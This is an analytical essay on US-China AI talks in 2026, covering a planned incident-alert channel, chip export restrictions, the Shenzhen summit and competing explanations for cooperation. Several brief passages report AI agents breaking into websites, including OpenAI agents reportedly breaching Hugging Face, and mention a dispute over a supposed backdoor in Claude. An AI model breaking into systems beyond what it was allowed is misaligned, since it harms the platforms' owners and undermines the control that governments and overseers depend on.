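Xi visited Washington in late September, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The two governments agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and to hold the next round of their dialogue in November. They did not agree on a name for the dialogue, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called the "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. Both describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

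Deciding what counts as an incident is harder. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents before it could warn the other.

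Such a channel could stop an accident from looking like an attack. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally disables a Chinese hospital's computers, and Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington did it on purpose. Washington then calls to say it was an accident. If Washington would make that call after 90% of accidents, but also after 30% of attacks to hide its guilt, the call should lower Beijing's estimate to 25%. A warning that arrived before the hospital noticed anything would be more convincing, because few attackers alert their victims. If Washington would send one after 90% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, Beijing's estimate should fall to about 5%.

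The channel would also have to work when relations were bad. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a line meant for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. By mid-November 2026, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

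### New chip limits and a meeting in Shenzhen

On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese organisations had been renting computing power in data centres outside China, which let them use chips they could not buy. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Xiao had advised in September against new restrictions just before a dialogue, and the November restriction came three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

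At that meeting, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua. Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders in the same city that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". He also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two governments' positions had shifted since Geneva, where the Americans had raised the danger of runaway AI and the Chinese had brushed it aside.

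Xi's position may reflect greater concern about AI, but it also suits a country that is behind, because coordination might slow the country that is ahead. Xi also risks little by asking for coordination if he expects Trump to refuse. It is unclear from his public remarks whether concern or strategic advantage mattered more to him.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting refers to keeping AI under human control but gives no limits on military systems, according to the Czech outlet Centrum.cz's *O životě a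 smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Bessent did not say whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike.

Trump then seemed to soften his position. On 20 November he said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI because it might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. At the same press conference he said "Whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, said in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seemed to want both countries to manage the risks while the United States kept its lead.

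Neither government appears to have published any results from the dialogue by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where the agenda reportedly includes AI regulation, trade and Taiwan. China has announced its own export controls on certain robots and their software from 29 December, according to the German investor site aktiencheck.de's *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a separate military agreement on preventing accidents has moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree about it.

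### What Americans think the talks can do

Some Americans doubt that talking to Beijing about AI will achieve much. Aalok Mehta, of the research centre CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times in May that formal talks on governing AI had almost no support among American policymakers, because they thought the winner of the race would take everything. Kimmel summarises the arguments of some critics, who say that long negotiations suit China because they delay changes it dislikes. These critics can point to the two countries' 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets online for commercial advantage. The promise depended on each government's intent, which neither trusted the other to judge, and it did not last.

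Chris McGuire, a former White House official, wants tighter export controls but thinks they are compatible with talks on AI safety. After the September summit, he said its limited results might be about as much as the two countries' relationship would allow. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes any agreement harder.

Advocates of talks mostly propose modest steps. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that technical experts regularly exchange methods for testing models and reducing specific dangers, without bargaining over them. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose that the two governments first agree on definitions of risks and incidents, then set up procedures for reporting incidents and reviewing them afterwards. They base the idea on an agreement under which the two militaries meet to discuss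 safety at sea, which shows that narrow, regular talks can survive a poor relationship.

Kimmel also supports talks, but found that people who had negotiated with China expected less from such talks. He asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial AI safety talks to rate twelve topics. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The sample was small, with thirteen people drawn from one diplomat's contacts and their referrals, but the difference suggests that people who have not had to negotiate a deal see more value in agreement about a danger.

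The modest approach avoids much of the problem of trust, because each country takes only the precautions it would want anyway. For the same reason, it cannot by itself produce a pause that each country would accept only if the other paused too. McGuire has suggested that the talks eventually place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. MacCarthy and Schonander think the governments need to build confidence before they discuss such constraints.

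### Why incidents seem to have mattered more than forecasts

Forecasts of disaster were public well before the governments made much progress. The heads of leading AI companies warned of extinction in May 2023, and American officials took similar concerns to Geneva a year later. Talks resumed only after Mythos found weaknesses in real software. The alert channel followed real break-ins by AI agents, and it would probably be used for very similar incidents.

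Forecasts may still have helped. Officials worried about Mythos partly because they expected other companies to build similar models, and the September summit came during a month of public warnings from AI researchers and executives. But a Chinese official could examine a software weakness or a record of a break-in without trusting an American forecast for 2030.

These incidents also drew attention to the danger of misuse. Both governments want to keep criminals from using AI to attack hospitals or make biological weapons, and they can discuss and work on this while still trying to build the most capable systems. Their shared fear of misuse therefore does not show whether they would give up an advantage to avoid losing control of AI.

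### How the four views fared

As their views of the risk moved closer, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue, a planned alert channel and some narrow promises about human control, but not to limits on the size, speed or capability of new AI systems. Supporters of shared forecasts would have hoped for more restraint, but they can fairly reply that nobody has tried their proposal. Neither government has publicly endorsed a probability of losing control of AI. Two presidents who both want human control might still privately disagree about that probability, with one putting it at 1% and the other at 30%.

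The outcome best matches the predictions of people who think the rivals disagree because their interests differ. They would expect the two countries to agree on precautions that require little sacrifice and on threats from criminals, and to keep competing over chips. Bessent's remark that the talks depended on America's lead also supports their view. But the view is hard to prove wrong, because if the two countries had agreed to pause, its supporters could have said that the countries' interests had changed.

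The evidence that greater awareness of the danger speeds up a race is mixed. Bessent treated the danger as a reason to compete, arguing in November that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But the United States had restricted chip sales to China since 2022, long before Mythos, and it still licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, though not of anything more advanced. The November rule was meant to slow China down, which is different from speeding up American development.

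Nobody has tested whether the two governments would trust the same AI forecaster. They distrusted each other's technology, as the dispute over the supposed backdoor in Claude shows. Yet they came to share some concerns without a common forecaster, because each could learn about the incidents from its own experts. Distrust may therefore hinder agreement less on dangers that have already left evidence than on a catastrophe that has never happened.

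These events can shift confidence in the four views only a little. Suppose someone is equally confident in two of them, that interests matter most and that shared knowledge brings restraint. If they thought this outcome was 60% likely under the first view and 30% likely under the second, it should raise their confidence in the first from 50% to 67%. Someone who expected even a successful effort to need five years to produce a limit would learn almost nothing from seven months of renewed contact.

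Much else changed between Geneva and Shenzhen. The United States had a new president who valued his personal relationship with Xi. His party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and an analyst quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) said this gave him a reason to want a trade deal that would help farmers. He was also under pressure over technology failures at home when he announced the joint guardrails. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, less than four weeks after the Miami summit, so if the presidents agree to limit AI there, it will be hard to tell whether they feared the technology or wanted to extend the truce.
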